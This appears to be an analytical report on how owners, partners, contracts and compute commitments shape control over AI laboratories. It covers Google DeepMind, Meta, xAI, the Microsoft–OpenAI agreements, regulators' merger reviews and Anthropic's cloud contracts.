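Google merged Brain and DeepMind, two laboratories with separate histories, code and research cultures, by internal announcement. If they had belonged to different owners, the merger would have needed an agreed price and the consent of both boards. *Should we break up Google DeepMind?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that regulators should review the merger even though it was internal, because it reduced competition for researchers and computing resources. Before the merger, a researcher who disliked the priorities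 at Brain could try to move to DeepMind without leaving Google, and the merger removed that option.

Hassabis publicly supported the merger, which gave him many more staff. But the new unit's main job was to build Gemini, Google's family of general models, so its scientists had less room to choose their own research.

Publication became harder too. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, after speaking to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, that the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also had to persuade more people before they could publish. Google had a commercial reason for caution, because OpenAI had built its business on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, so the embargo limits its most valuable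 work rather than all publication.

Hassabis's own management tightened the rules, so this was not simply an owner overruling scientists. A research leader who gains authority inside a large company may end up enforcing the company's interests against other researchers.

The 2014 promise about military use also seems to have lapsed. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to pursue weapons or certain kinds of surveillance. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. He may have changed his mind for good reasons, but staff who had relied on the old commitment could do little except petition, complain or leave.

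### Meta: 61% of the votes

Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes but leave most decisions to Pichai. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling shareholder, chairman and chief executive. He has about 61% of the votes and roughly 13% of the equity, according to a shareholder proposal in *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* from PRI, an investor network that supports responsible investment.

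Mark Zuckerberg's votes come from Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and he owns nearly all of them. The effect is easy to calculate from the attendance figures that Meta (2026) reported to regulators for its annual meeting on 27 May 2026.

| Shares present | Number | Votes | Share of votes present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, one vote each | 1.76 billion | 1.76 billion | 34% |
| Class B, ten votes each | 0.34 billion | 3.42 billion | 66% |

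If every Class A holder at the meeting had voted the same way, they would still have lost by almost two to one. Higher turnout would not have changed the outcome, because all Class A shares together carry only about 39% of the total vote.

Outside shareholders keep trying to change this. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* records a proposal that the board move to one vote per share, perhaps over seven years, and its supporters' claim that 84% of outside shareholders backed the idea in 2024. At the 2026 meeting's turnout, 84% of the Class A votes would have been about 28% of the total. Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI* (2026) reports that the outside proposals failed again that year.

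Meta's researchers can't expect help from shareholders who share their doubts, and the board is unlikely to help either, since Zuckerberg's votes elect it. One director, Dina Powell McCormick, left the board for a senior management job, and Meta's 2026 proxy statement describes her as co-leading the group in charge of the company's computing infrastructure.

### LeCun and the 2025 reorganisation

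For more than a decade, Zuckerberg gave his researchers a lot of freedom. In 2013 he hired Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, to found the laboratory now called FAIR (Fundamental AI Research). LeCun wanted it to publish openly and pursue long-term questions, and it mostly did.

He also came to think that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He preferred world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves from video and other sensory data. Zuckerberg wanted better language models quickly, especially after Meta's Llama 4 disappointed developers in April 2025.

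In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Zuckerberg then put Meta's AI work, including FAIR, into a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award for his research, now reported to Wang.

Meta then split the new organisation into four groups in August, one of which, TBD Lab, would build the largest models. In October it cut about 600 jobs from FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups, but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The Information reported the same month that Meta had added another review before FAIR could publish papers, and that LeCun had considered stepping down over it.

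LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company working on world models. In an interview with the Financial Times in January 2026, he said Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole generative AI group. Speaking about Wang, LeCun also said that nobody tells a researcher like himself what to do.

Zuckerberg could not make LeCun work on language models, but he could direct Meta's money, chips and hiring to them, and LeCun's expertise in AI gave him no way to block this. LeCun's reputation helped him much more outside the company, where investors were willing to fund the research he preferred. It is too early to tell which of them was right about the science.

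### xAI: every co-founder gone

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 with eleven co-founders, mostly researchers from laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI. All eleven had reportedly left by 28 March 2026, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026). The last two to leave were Manuel Kroiss, who led pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), and Ross Nordeen, a close aide to Musk.

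xAI lost all eleven of Musk's co-founders in about three years, which indicates a problem beyond normal turnover. They did not all leave for the same reason. Igor Babuschkin said in August 2025 that he wanted to invest in AI safety research. Others gave little explanation, so the departures can't all be read as opposition to Musk.

Musk twice changed what kind of company xAI's researchers worked for. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), xAI acquired X, the social network, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. Musk controlled the companies on both sides of each deal. The second deal valued xAI at $250 billion and made the research company part of a business that also launches rockets and sells satellite internet.

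In March 2026, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations (Bloomberg Government, *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs*, 2026). He compared this to an earlier process at Tesla (Fortune, 2026). A stronger board might have made him explain why the team he had picked was now the wrong one.

After SpaceX's listing in June 2026, Musk held most of the votes but less than half of the equity. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, the second amendment to its prospectus, put his share of the votes at 82.3% if the underwriters took up their option to buy extra shares, and SpaceX (2026) later confirmed that they had. A letter from a group of shareholders, written before the final figures were known and described by Fortune, put his equity stake at 42%.

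Musk owns most of the Class B shares, which have ten votes each. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five on a nine-member board. All shareholders vote together on the other four, and Musk has a majority of those votes too. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director, and the shareholders' letter concluded that he can't be fired unless he votes for it.

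SpaceX also makes it unusually hard for shareholders to sue. Anyone suing on the company's behalf needs 3% of its shares, worth about $53 billion at the offer price. At Anthropic, $2 million of stock is enough to sue over its public purpose, although that is a narrower kind of claim. SpaceX's bylaws also rule out class actions and jury trials. These rules affect xAI's researchers only indirectly, by removing most of the outside pressure that might have made Musk listen to them.

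Musk's power depends on holding a majority of the Class B stock, and Class B shares generally convert to ordinary shares when their owner sells them. If he sold enough of them, the remaining Class B holders could gain the right to choose most of the board.

### What Musk did with the laboratory

Musk's decisions since the listing show how far an owner can change a laboratory's purpose. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, giving Musk a new group of experts to replace the one he had lost. At about the same time, according to *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), he told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind" and that he was not used to losing.

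Musk also began renting xAI's compute to its competitors. The Information's *How SpaceX’s AI Unit Turned Itself Into an AI Cloud Firm* reports that he was reluctant at first, but that by the summer SpaceX was also discussing a lease with Microsoft. Kitson's *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that Anthropic alone was paying about $3.1 billion a month by November. According to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026), such rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and Musk warned engineers that they could lose their jobs for wasting GPUs, the chips used to train and run models.

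xAI's own researchers now compete for chips with paying customers as well as with each other, and Musk decides who gets them. A month-long experiment, for example, might occupy chips that a customer would pay $50 million to use for that month. In November 2026, SpaceX's AI group laid off about 60 people who had worked on Grok Imagine, its image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who had overseen image generation, had already left in March.

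### Do these owners defer to their experts?

Researchers at these companies still have some power, because the owners often follow expert advice and sometimes pay a lot for it. Hassabis is the best example. After losing the argument over DeepMind's independence, he gained control of Google Brain in 2023, more of Google's model-building teams in April 2024, and the Gemini app team that October. He probably has more influence over AI at Google than he would have had running a small independent company.

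Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT, gained authority much faster. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that he had threatened to return to OpenAI within days of joining Meta, and had signed the paperwork. He had a credible offer from a rival, though no votes or board seat, and Meta made him chief scientist of its new organisation shortly afterwards.

Both men had real authority in Aghion and Tirole's sense, but the owner could take it back. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argued in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss cannot bindingly delegate decisions within a firm, because the boss can always overrule a subordinate later. The boss can promise not to, but will keep that promise only while it benefits the boss.

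A simple version of their reasoning helps explain why Hassabis rose while LeCun lost ground. Suppose a research leader is worth $1 billion a year more to the owner than the best available replacement, and overruling the leader would end the relationship. If the owner discounts future money at 10% a year, the relationship is worth $10 billion, so the owner will accept a decision that costs $3 billion. If the owner then loses confidence and thinks the leader is worth only $200 million a year more than a replacement, the relationship is worth $2 billion and the owner will overrule the same decision, even though nobody's legal rights have changed.

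The numbers are invented, but Zuckerberg's loss of confidence after Llama 4 seems to have worked roughly this way. He kept relying on experts but chose different ones, and they got the compute. An owner like this can defer to researchers on nearly every technical question and still settle the disputes between them, which often involve a laboratory's most important decisions.

The model also suggests that a research leader is safest when the owner can see results and has no good replacement for the leader. Hassabis could point to Gemini's recovery. LeCun's research might take ten years to produce results, so Zuckerberg had to take its value on trust.

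An owner's power can also harm the laboratory, however, as it seems to have done at xAI. Burnham's critics were right that Musk could lose every co-founder and remain in charge. The managerialists were also right that expertise is hard to replace, since xAI had fallen behind by Musk's own reported account. Its data centres held their value much better than its research programme did, and he could rent them to the laboratories that had the researchers.

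## Licences, exclusivity and vetoes in partnership contracts

Microsoft could have blocked OpenAI's 2025 restructuring under a 2019 agreement. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive who works on corporate deals, testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" at OpenAI but that the agreement required its approval for a restructuring of this kind. GeekWire, a technology news site, reported his testimony after reading more than 200 documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit.

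A partner has to negotiate each power over a laboratory separately and can use it only within the terms of the contract. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, by contrast, can redirect their laboratories because they control the companies that own them.

| Right | What the partner can do | Where the right stops |
|---|---|---|
| Licence to models | Run the laboratory's models and sell products built on them | The laboratory chooses what to train next |
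| Licence to research methods | Use the techniques behind the models | Worth little without staff who can apply them |
| Exclusive hosting or sales | Keep rival cloud companies from offering the models | The laboratory can still decline to release a model |
| Revenue share | Collect part of the laboratory's sales | Gives no say over prices or products |
| Consent right | Block the decisions on an agreed list | Cannot force a decision, or block one that is not on the list |
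| Consultation right | Comment before the laboratory decides | The laboratory can ignore the comments |
| Board observer | Attend board meetings and read the papers | Cannot vote |

Several of these rights also give the partner confidential information. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a board that knows little has to approve most of what its researchers propose. A cloud company that hosts a laboratory's training runs and can study its methods may know more about the work than some of the laboratory's directors, which would help it use any veto it holds well.

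### The 2019 contract

Microsoft and OpenAI have changed their contract several times since 2019. These are the main terms.

| Version | Microsoft's access to the technology | Hosting and sales | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Commercial licence to technology short of AGI | Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is the exclusive host | The licence does not cover AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Broadly the same | Azure remains the exclusive host | AGI arrives when systems can earn about $100 billion in profits |
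| October 2025 | Models and products through 2032, research methods until 2030 at the latest | API access only on Azure, most other products on any cloud | Ends research rights, exclusivity and the revenue share, once a panel verifies it |
| February 2026 | Unchanged | Azure exclusivity covers "stateless" APIs | Unchanged |
| April 2026 | Non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032 | Any cloud, but Azure first | Apparently nothing |

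(An API is an interface through which other companies' software can use a model.)

OpenAI was not in a strong bargaining position before the first of these deals. In 2017 it wanted 10,000 servers to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, and Microsoft turned it down because of the cost. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". He had changed his mind by June 2019, after looking closely at how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training models.

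Sam Altman later texted Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind without many billions of dollars, and that Microsoft seemed the best way to get them "with the least compromise" (The Verge, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*).

OpenAI (2019) announced a $1 billion investment that made Microsoft its exclusive cloud provider and preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technology. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology. Fortune noted that some of Microsoft's cash might return to Microsoft as payments for cloud services.

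The announcement did not mention a veto. However, an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found among the court documents, lists "Major Decisions" that needed the approval of OpenAI's limited partners, the outside investors in its for-profit arm. These included changes to the company's structure, payments to partners, mergers and dissolution. The limited partners decided by majority, weighted by contribution. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the total, so it alone could give or withhold their approval. If the 85% reflects the $1 billion, the other limited partners together had contributed less than $200 million.

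Microsoft gained exclusive hosting and a veto over structural change. OpenAI gained Microsoft's investment and kept the right to choose which models to license and the right to withhold AGI altogether, both of which mattered to its researchers. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, seems to have been comfortable with these terms. She wrote in July 2019 that the cap on investors' profits was hardly constraining, and that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would make far more from Azure than from its capped return.

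An exclusive licence can still leave a laboratory with considerable freedom. Microsoft took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, in September 2020. Altman told Musk that Microsoft had a copy to use in its own products, but that OpenAI could still release its work and sell access to the model through its API. Musk was not persuaded and suggested that OpenAI at least change its name.

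Microsoft also influenced OpenAI through the prospect of future investment. Mira Murati, then a senior OpenAI executive, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI needed to reach $100 million in revenue to keep receiving money from Microsoft. Her notes from 2022 describe this as the goal cited most inside the company. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales operation, although no clause in the licence required it to do so.

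### Defining AGI by profits

A clause that ends a licence when AGI arrives needs some way to tell when that has happened. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, a news item on the trial exhibits, quotes the definition in the 2019 contract, "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's charter uses nearly the same words, which are reasonable for a mission statement. In a contract with billions of dollars at stake, the two companies could argue for years about what "most" and "economically valuable" mean.

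The 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes The Information's account of documents that OpenAI gave to investors. Under these, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion in total.

OpenAI's researchers were well placed to judge whether a system outperformed people at most kinds of work, but the new test, whether it could earn $100 billion, was a matter for accountants and investors. The new test also meant that Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could afford to pay the early investors everything it owed them. Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target return of $92 billion on about $13 billion of investment, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted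 $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). If the two figures count profits in the same way, most of the $100 billion would have gone to Microsoft.

Published accounts disagree about whether the board could still declare AGI on grounds other than profit. As The Information words it, profit is the only test. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says that either a declaration of AGI, which only OpenAI's board could make, or reaching a profit threshold could end Microsoft's access to later models. It also says the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself. If TechRepublic is right, Microsoft had some protection from a hasty declaration of AGI but still depended heavily on a board it didn't elect.

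OpenAI's need for compute probably explains why it accepted a profit test. In January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release, Altman told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that OpenAI had reached its limit of 6 million daily users and turned away 50 million people. Microsoft invested $10 billion that month. But the negotiations had begun the previous summer, before anyone knew how popular ChatGPT would be, so Microsoft was also taking more risk than it now appears.

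### Influence without a seat

The approval rights did not help Microsoft in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The memo's examples of Major Decisions do not include dismissing the chief executive, and the directors did not consult Microsoft. Murati warned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard.

Microsoft had more influence over what happened next, partly because it had offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. While negotiating his return, Altman texted Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, about possible directors. Nadella answered "No" to one name, and Scott gave another a "strong no". GeekWire calls this a "shadow veto".

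The phrase is a little too strong. Smith thought that giving Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, a say over Altman's future was "too risky". Altman replied that he would accept Summers and asked whether Microsoft could live with it. Summers joined the board. Microsoft's objections clearly influenced Altman, but he could go ahead despite at least one of them.

OpenAI then gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on its board. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. It told OpenAI that it no longer needed an observer because the new board had made good progress. Microsoft lost little by giving up the position, since it still had the licence, the exclusivity and the veto.

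### October 2025: the veto pays off

Microsoft's veto became far more valuable once OpenAI wanted to become an ordinary company with uncapped shares. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to make the change, and a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing it by the end of 2025, so delay would have hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft.

But Microsoft was also at risk, because OpenAI might declare AGI before Microsoft's licence had paid off. OpenAI had also begun to depend less on Azure. In January 2025, Microsoft had replaced its exclusive right to host OpenAI with a right of first refusal, under which OpenAI had to offer Microsoft new computing work before going elsewhere.

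The terms that OpenAI (2025) published in October reflect both its own worries and Microsoft's. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, because an independent panel of experts would have to verify its declaration. Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, set well above what the leading models then used.

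Microsoft agreed to support OpenAI's restructuring and gave up its right of first refusal. OpenAI could now offer most of its products on any cloud, release some models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and keep its consumer hardware out of the licence. OpenAI also promised to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services.

Microsoft's rights to research methods are narrower than they sound, because the agreement has an unusual definition of "research IP": the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. Microsoft's access to these methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The definition excludes model designs, weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models, so Microsoft would keep its rights to those for longer.

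Research IP also includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, but Microsoft might still have had rights to that model. The "guardrails" may deal with such a case, though neither company has published them.

The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* objected that the companies had not named the panel's members or its criteria, and that Altman and Nadella did not share a definition of AGI. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and under the October terms the payments would have stopped once the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI had revenue of $50 billion a year, that would have saved it $10 billion a year. This would have given OpenAI's researchers a strong financial reason to think they had succeeded, and Microsoft an equally strong reason to doubt it.

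Microsoft may no longer have the veto it held in this negotiation. That veto came from the old partnership agreement, and neither the October 2025 terms nor later public summaries mention a replacement. The OpenAI Foundation now holds the approval rights over mergers and other major changes.

### 2026: exclusivity ends

OpenAI tested the remaining exclusivity within four months, announcing on 27 February 2026 that Amazon would become the exclusive outside cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a product for building and managing teams of AI agents (OpenAI, 2026). The two companies would also build a "stateful" system for running agents on Amazon's cloud.

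The word "stateful" mattered legally because Azure was still the exclusive cloud for stateless APIs, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with Microsoft on the same day. A stateless API handles each request separately and stores nothing between them, while an agent that works on a project for a week needs a system that keeps a record of its earlier work. If an Amazon customer's work led to a stateless request to an OpenAI model, Azure would host it. Azure would also keep hosting Frontier itself, even though Amazon was selling it.

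Microsoft gave up no contractual rights in February. The licence, the revenue share and the AGI process stayed the same, and according to the statement, the contract had always allowed deals like Amazon's. But Amazon gained the right to sell a major OpenAI product in a fast-growing part of the market, and exclusivity over one kind of interface becomes less valuable as customers move to another. OpenAI could now also bargain with Microsoft knowing that another very large cloud company wanted its business.

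Two months later, Microsoft gave up exclusivity. The agreement that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April lets OpenAI offer all its products on any cloud. They still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but OpenAI can now grant similar licences to others. The announcement does not mention research methods, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's rights to them changed.

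In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue when it resells OpenAI's products on Azure, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI still pays Microsoft, and *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the rate stays at 20%, but that the payments are now guaranteed only through 2030 and are subject to a cap the companies did not disclose. A summary on Ground News' *Michigan's $20 Million OpenAI Bet Becomes A $2 Billion Jackpot*, citing Reuters, puts the cap at $38 billion.

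At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. Assuming the cap counts payments from April 2026 and the share applies to all revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap before the end of 2030 if its revenue averaged more than about $41 billion a year. Its revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, so the cap could easily save it money.

The payments are also now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and he is probably right. Microsoft gained certainty, because OpenAI lost the chance to end the payments early through a declaration or panel decision that it had reached AGI. OpenAI had already agreed in October 2025 to license models built after AGI. But its researchers can now argue about whether a model is AGI without billions of dollars depending on the answer.

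Neither company could easily have left the partnership. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reports that Microsoft's filings suggest about 70% of its AI revenue came from OpenAI. Microsoft was both a supplier worried about its largest AI customer and a shareholder that would gain if OpenAI sold more through Amazon. It also began preparing to do without OpenAI. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, a June 2026 article by the technology journalist Tim Sweezy, described the new contract as freeing Microsoft to compete with OpenAI directly.

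### What regulators found

Musk was worried about Microsoft's contractual rights well before he sued. In May 2023 he arranged for his advisers to inspect documents at OpenAI's offices, and wrote that he feared Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". Michigan Public (2026) reported that his claim against Microsoft was dismissed on timing grounds, so the dismissal is not evidence of how much control Microsoft had.

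Musk's phrase has a more exact meaning in UK merger law, which recognises three levels of control. A company has material influence if it can significantly affect another's commercial policy. Holding more than 25% of the votes is usually enough, because it allows the holder to block special resolutions, but a smaller stake, a board position or a commercial agreement may also be enough. A company has de facto control if it determines the other's policy in practice without holding most of the votes. A controlling interest normally means a majority of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

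The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK regulator, began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, a few weeks after Altman's return. In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained de facto control, so there was no new merger to investigate. By then it was too late to review the 2019 change, because the authority generally has four months to act once a merger becomes public.

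The authority took more than a year to reach its decision, and the evidence changed during that time. Microsoft lost exclusive hosting in January 2025, which made OpenAI less dependent on it. Joel Bamford, the authority's head of mergers, stressed that the decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

In 2024 the authority had considered the partnerships of Anthropic's two largest partners, Amazon and Google. In September it decided that it could not review Amazon's partnership, because Anthropic's UK turnover was not above £70 million and the two companies did not together supply 25% of any relevant UK market. It therefore did not need to decide whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic, although the decision is sometimes described as a finding that Amazon had none. In November it found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic.

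Later evidence supports the decision on Google. In March 2025, The New York Times reported, citing court filings, that Google owned 14% of Anthropic but had no voting rights, board seats or board observer. The documents from Musk's case also support the finding about Microsoft, because a veto over mergers and restructuring gives substantial power over a company's policy. The European Commission applied a different test to the Microsoft partnership and concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

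The US Federal Trade Commission took a broader approach, ordering Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic in January 2024 to hand over information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had received equity and revenue shares, along with various rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to exclusivity. The laboratories had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The cloud companies also gained access to confidential technical and business information.

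The staff saw three risks to competition. The partnerships might leave other AI companies short of compute and skilled engineers, and could make it expensive for a laboratory to change cloud provider. They also gave the cloud companies information about AI development that their rivals couldn't get. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It described many terms in general language, so it is hard to tell how strong any one partner's rights were.

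The court documents come closer to showing who wins when researchers and partners disagree, a question none of these authorities was asking. Musk's lawyers selected the documents to support his case, so they should show Microsoft at its most domineering. GeekWire's account of them describes Microsoft refusing to pay for a project, pressing OpenAI to charge for ChatGPT sooner and objecting to directors, but gives no example of Microsoft overruling a decision about how to train a model. That fits the distinction between allocative and operational control quite well, although refusing to pay for computing power can end a research project as surely as ordering it to stop.

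### Licensing the technology and hiring the team

A large company can also get most of what it wants from a laboratory without a long partnership or an acquisition, by paying for a licence to the technology and hiring the people who built it. The laboratory survives as a legal entity, with its old shareholders and any staff who did not move.

Microsoft hired most of the roughly 70 employees of Inflection AI, Mustafa Suleyman's start-up, in March 2024. Suleyman became head of a new division, Microsoft AI, and his co-founder Karén Simonyan became the division's chief scientist. Reuters reported that Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models, with about $30 million for Inflection's agreement not to sue over the hiring.

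Inflection used the fee to pay investors, some of whom reportedly got back one and a half times what they had put in. The fee was too small to give every investor that return, because Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion, some of it from Microsoft. The investors also kept their shares in the remaining company. Under a new chief executive, Sean White, Inflection stopped trying to build a leading consumer chatbot and concentrated on selling AI to businesses.

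In September 2024 the UK authority decided that hiring Inflection's team and licensing its technology together amounted to acquiring a business, so it could review the deal as a merger. It cleared the deal because Inflection had been only a weak competitor. The European Commission also thought the deal was a merger, but dropped the matter after a court ruling narrowed its power to review small deals and the member states withdrew their requests for a review.

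OpenAI's agreement to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion lapsed in July 2025, and Microsoft's contract with OpenAI played a part. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI did not want Microsoft, which sells a competing coding tool, to get Windsurf's technology through its licence from OpenAI. The two companies had not resolved this when the deal lapsed. The licence, signed years earlier, thus gave Microsoft leverage over the acquisition, though nobody has shown that Microsoft had a formal right to block it.

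Google paid $2.4 billion for a non-exclusive licence from Windsurf but bought no shares in the company. It also hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and about 40 researchers and engineers for Google DeepMind. TechCrunch later reported that about half the money went to Windsurf's investors, who had put in roughly $243 million, and the other half to compensation for the people Google hired.

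In an ordinary acquisition, the buyer pays for the company's shares, so an employee with vested shares or options gets a portion of the price. In a licence-and-hire deal, the fee goes to the company, whose board decides how much to pass on. The buyer negotiates pay separately with the people it wants. The founders may help set the deal's terms for the company they are leaving while agreeing their own terms with the company they are joining. A non-exclusive licence can avoid the shareholder vote that Delaware law requires before a company sells substantially all its assets, because the company still owns the technology.

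About 250 employees remained at Windsurf, which still had a product and paying customers but had lost its founders. Three days later Cognition, a rival maker of coding agents, agreed to buy the rest of the company, reportedly for about $250 million. Cognition promised every remaining employee a share of the proceeds and early vesting of their stock. Within about three weeks it had laid off 30 of them and offered the others buyouts.

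## Computing power as a means of control

By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed contracts for $895.4 billion of compute and supporting infrastructure. Its third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, and at that rate paying for them would take thirteen years of revenue. Amazon and Google supply much of this compute and could, in principle, use that position to influence Anthropic's research, even though their large stakes in the company don't let them outvote its founders.

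The total has since risen slightly, to $900.9 billion, according to the 10 November prospectus amendment cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion of the earlier total, just under a quarter, depended on conditions or came with termination rights.

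### From order to default

A laboratory has to order compute years before it knows how much it will need. Dario Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic could lose customers to competitors if it ordered too little and be unable to pay if it ordered too much. He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which means it expects to grow faster than that about nine times in ten.

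The supplier usually reserves capacity in return for a minimum commitment, a promise to pay for a set amount of compute whether or not the laboratory uses it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists Anthropic's three largest minimum commitments to cloud companies and averages each over the life of its contract.

| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
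|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Which side has leverage changes as a contract proceeds.

| Step | What helps the supplier | What helps the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Chips are scarce and other buyers are waiting | Several suppliers want the contract |
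| Reservation | The laboratory plans its training around this supplier's chips | The supplier can't sell the same capacity to a higher bidder |
| Minimum commitment | The laboratory pays even for capacity it no longer wants | The supplier builds data centres that it needs the laboratory to pay for |
| Delivery | A late data centre can hold up a model | The laboratory may be able to cancel what is late |
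| Payment | A missed payment can make later ones due at once | The supplier has already spent money on the chips |
| Termination | A supplier with a short notice period can take capacity back | A laboratory with a short notice period can move elsewhere |

A minimum spending commitment also affects which chips researchers use, without the provider having to tell them which to choose. If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it pays the difference, known as a true-up. Suppose it has promised Google $16 billion for a year, must settle any shortfall annually, and expects to use only $12 billion of compute. It could use another $4 billion of compute on Google's chips at no extra cost, while buying the same capacity from a rival cloud company at half the price would add $2 billion to its spending.

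Microsoft's contract gives Anthropic more protection before delivery by letting it cancel any undelivered instalment of capacity. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late. Cancelling is a weak threat if Anthropic can't find chips elsewhere, but the right could be valuable in a slump, when Anthropic might want to reduce what it owes.

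After delivery, Anthropic can end its contract with Microsoft only if Microsoft breaches it. It can end its contract with Amazon only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Anthropic's own customers are much freer to leave. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay by usage, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, they had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future business.

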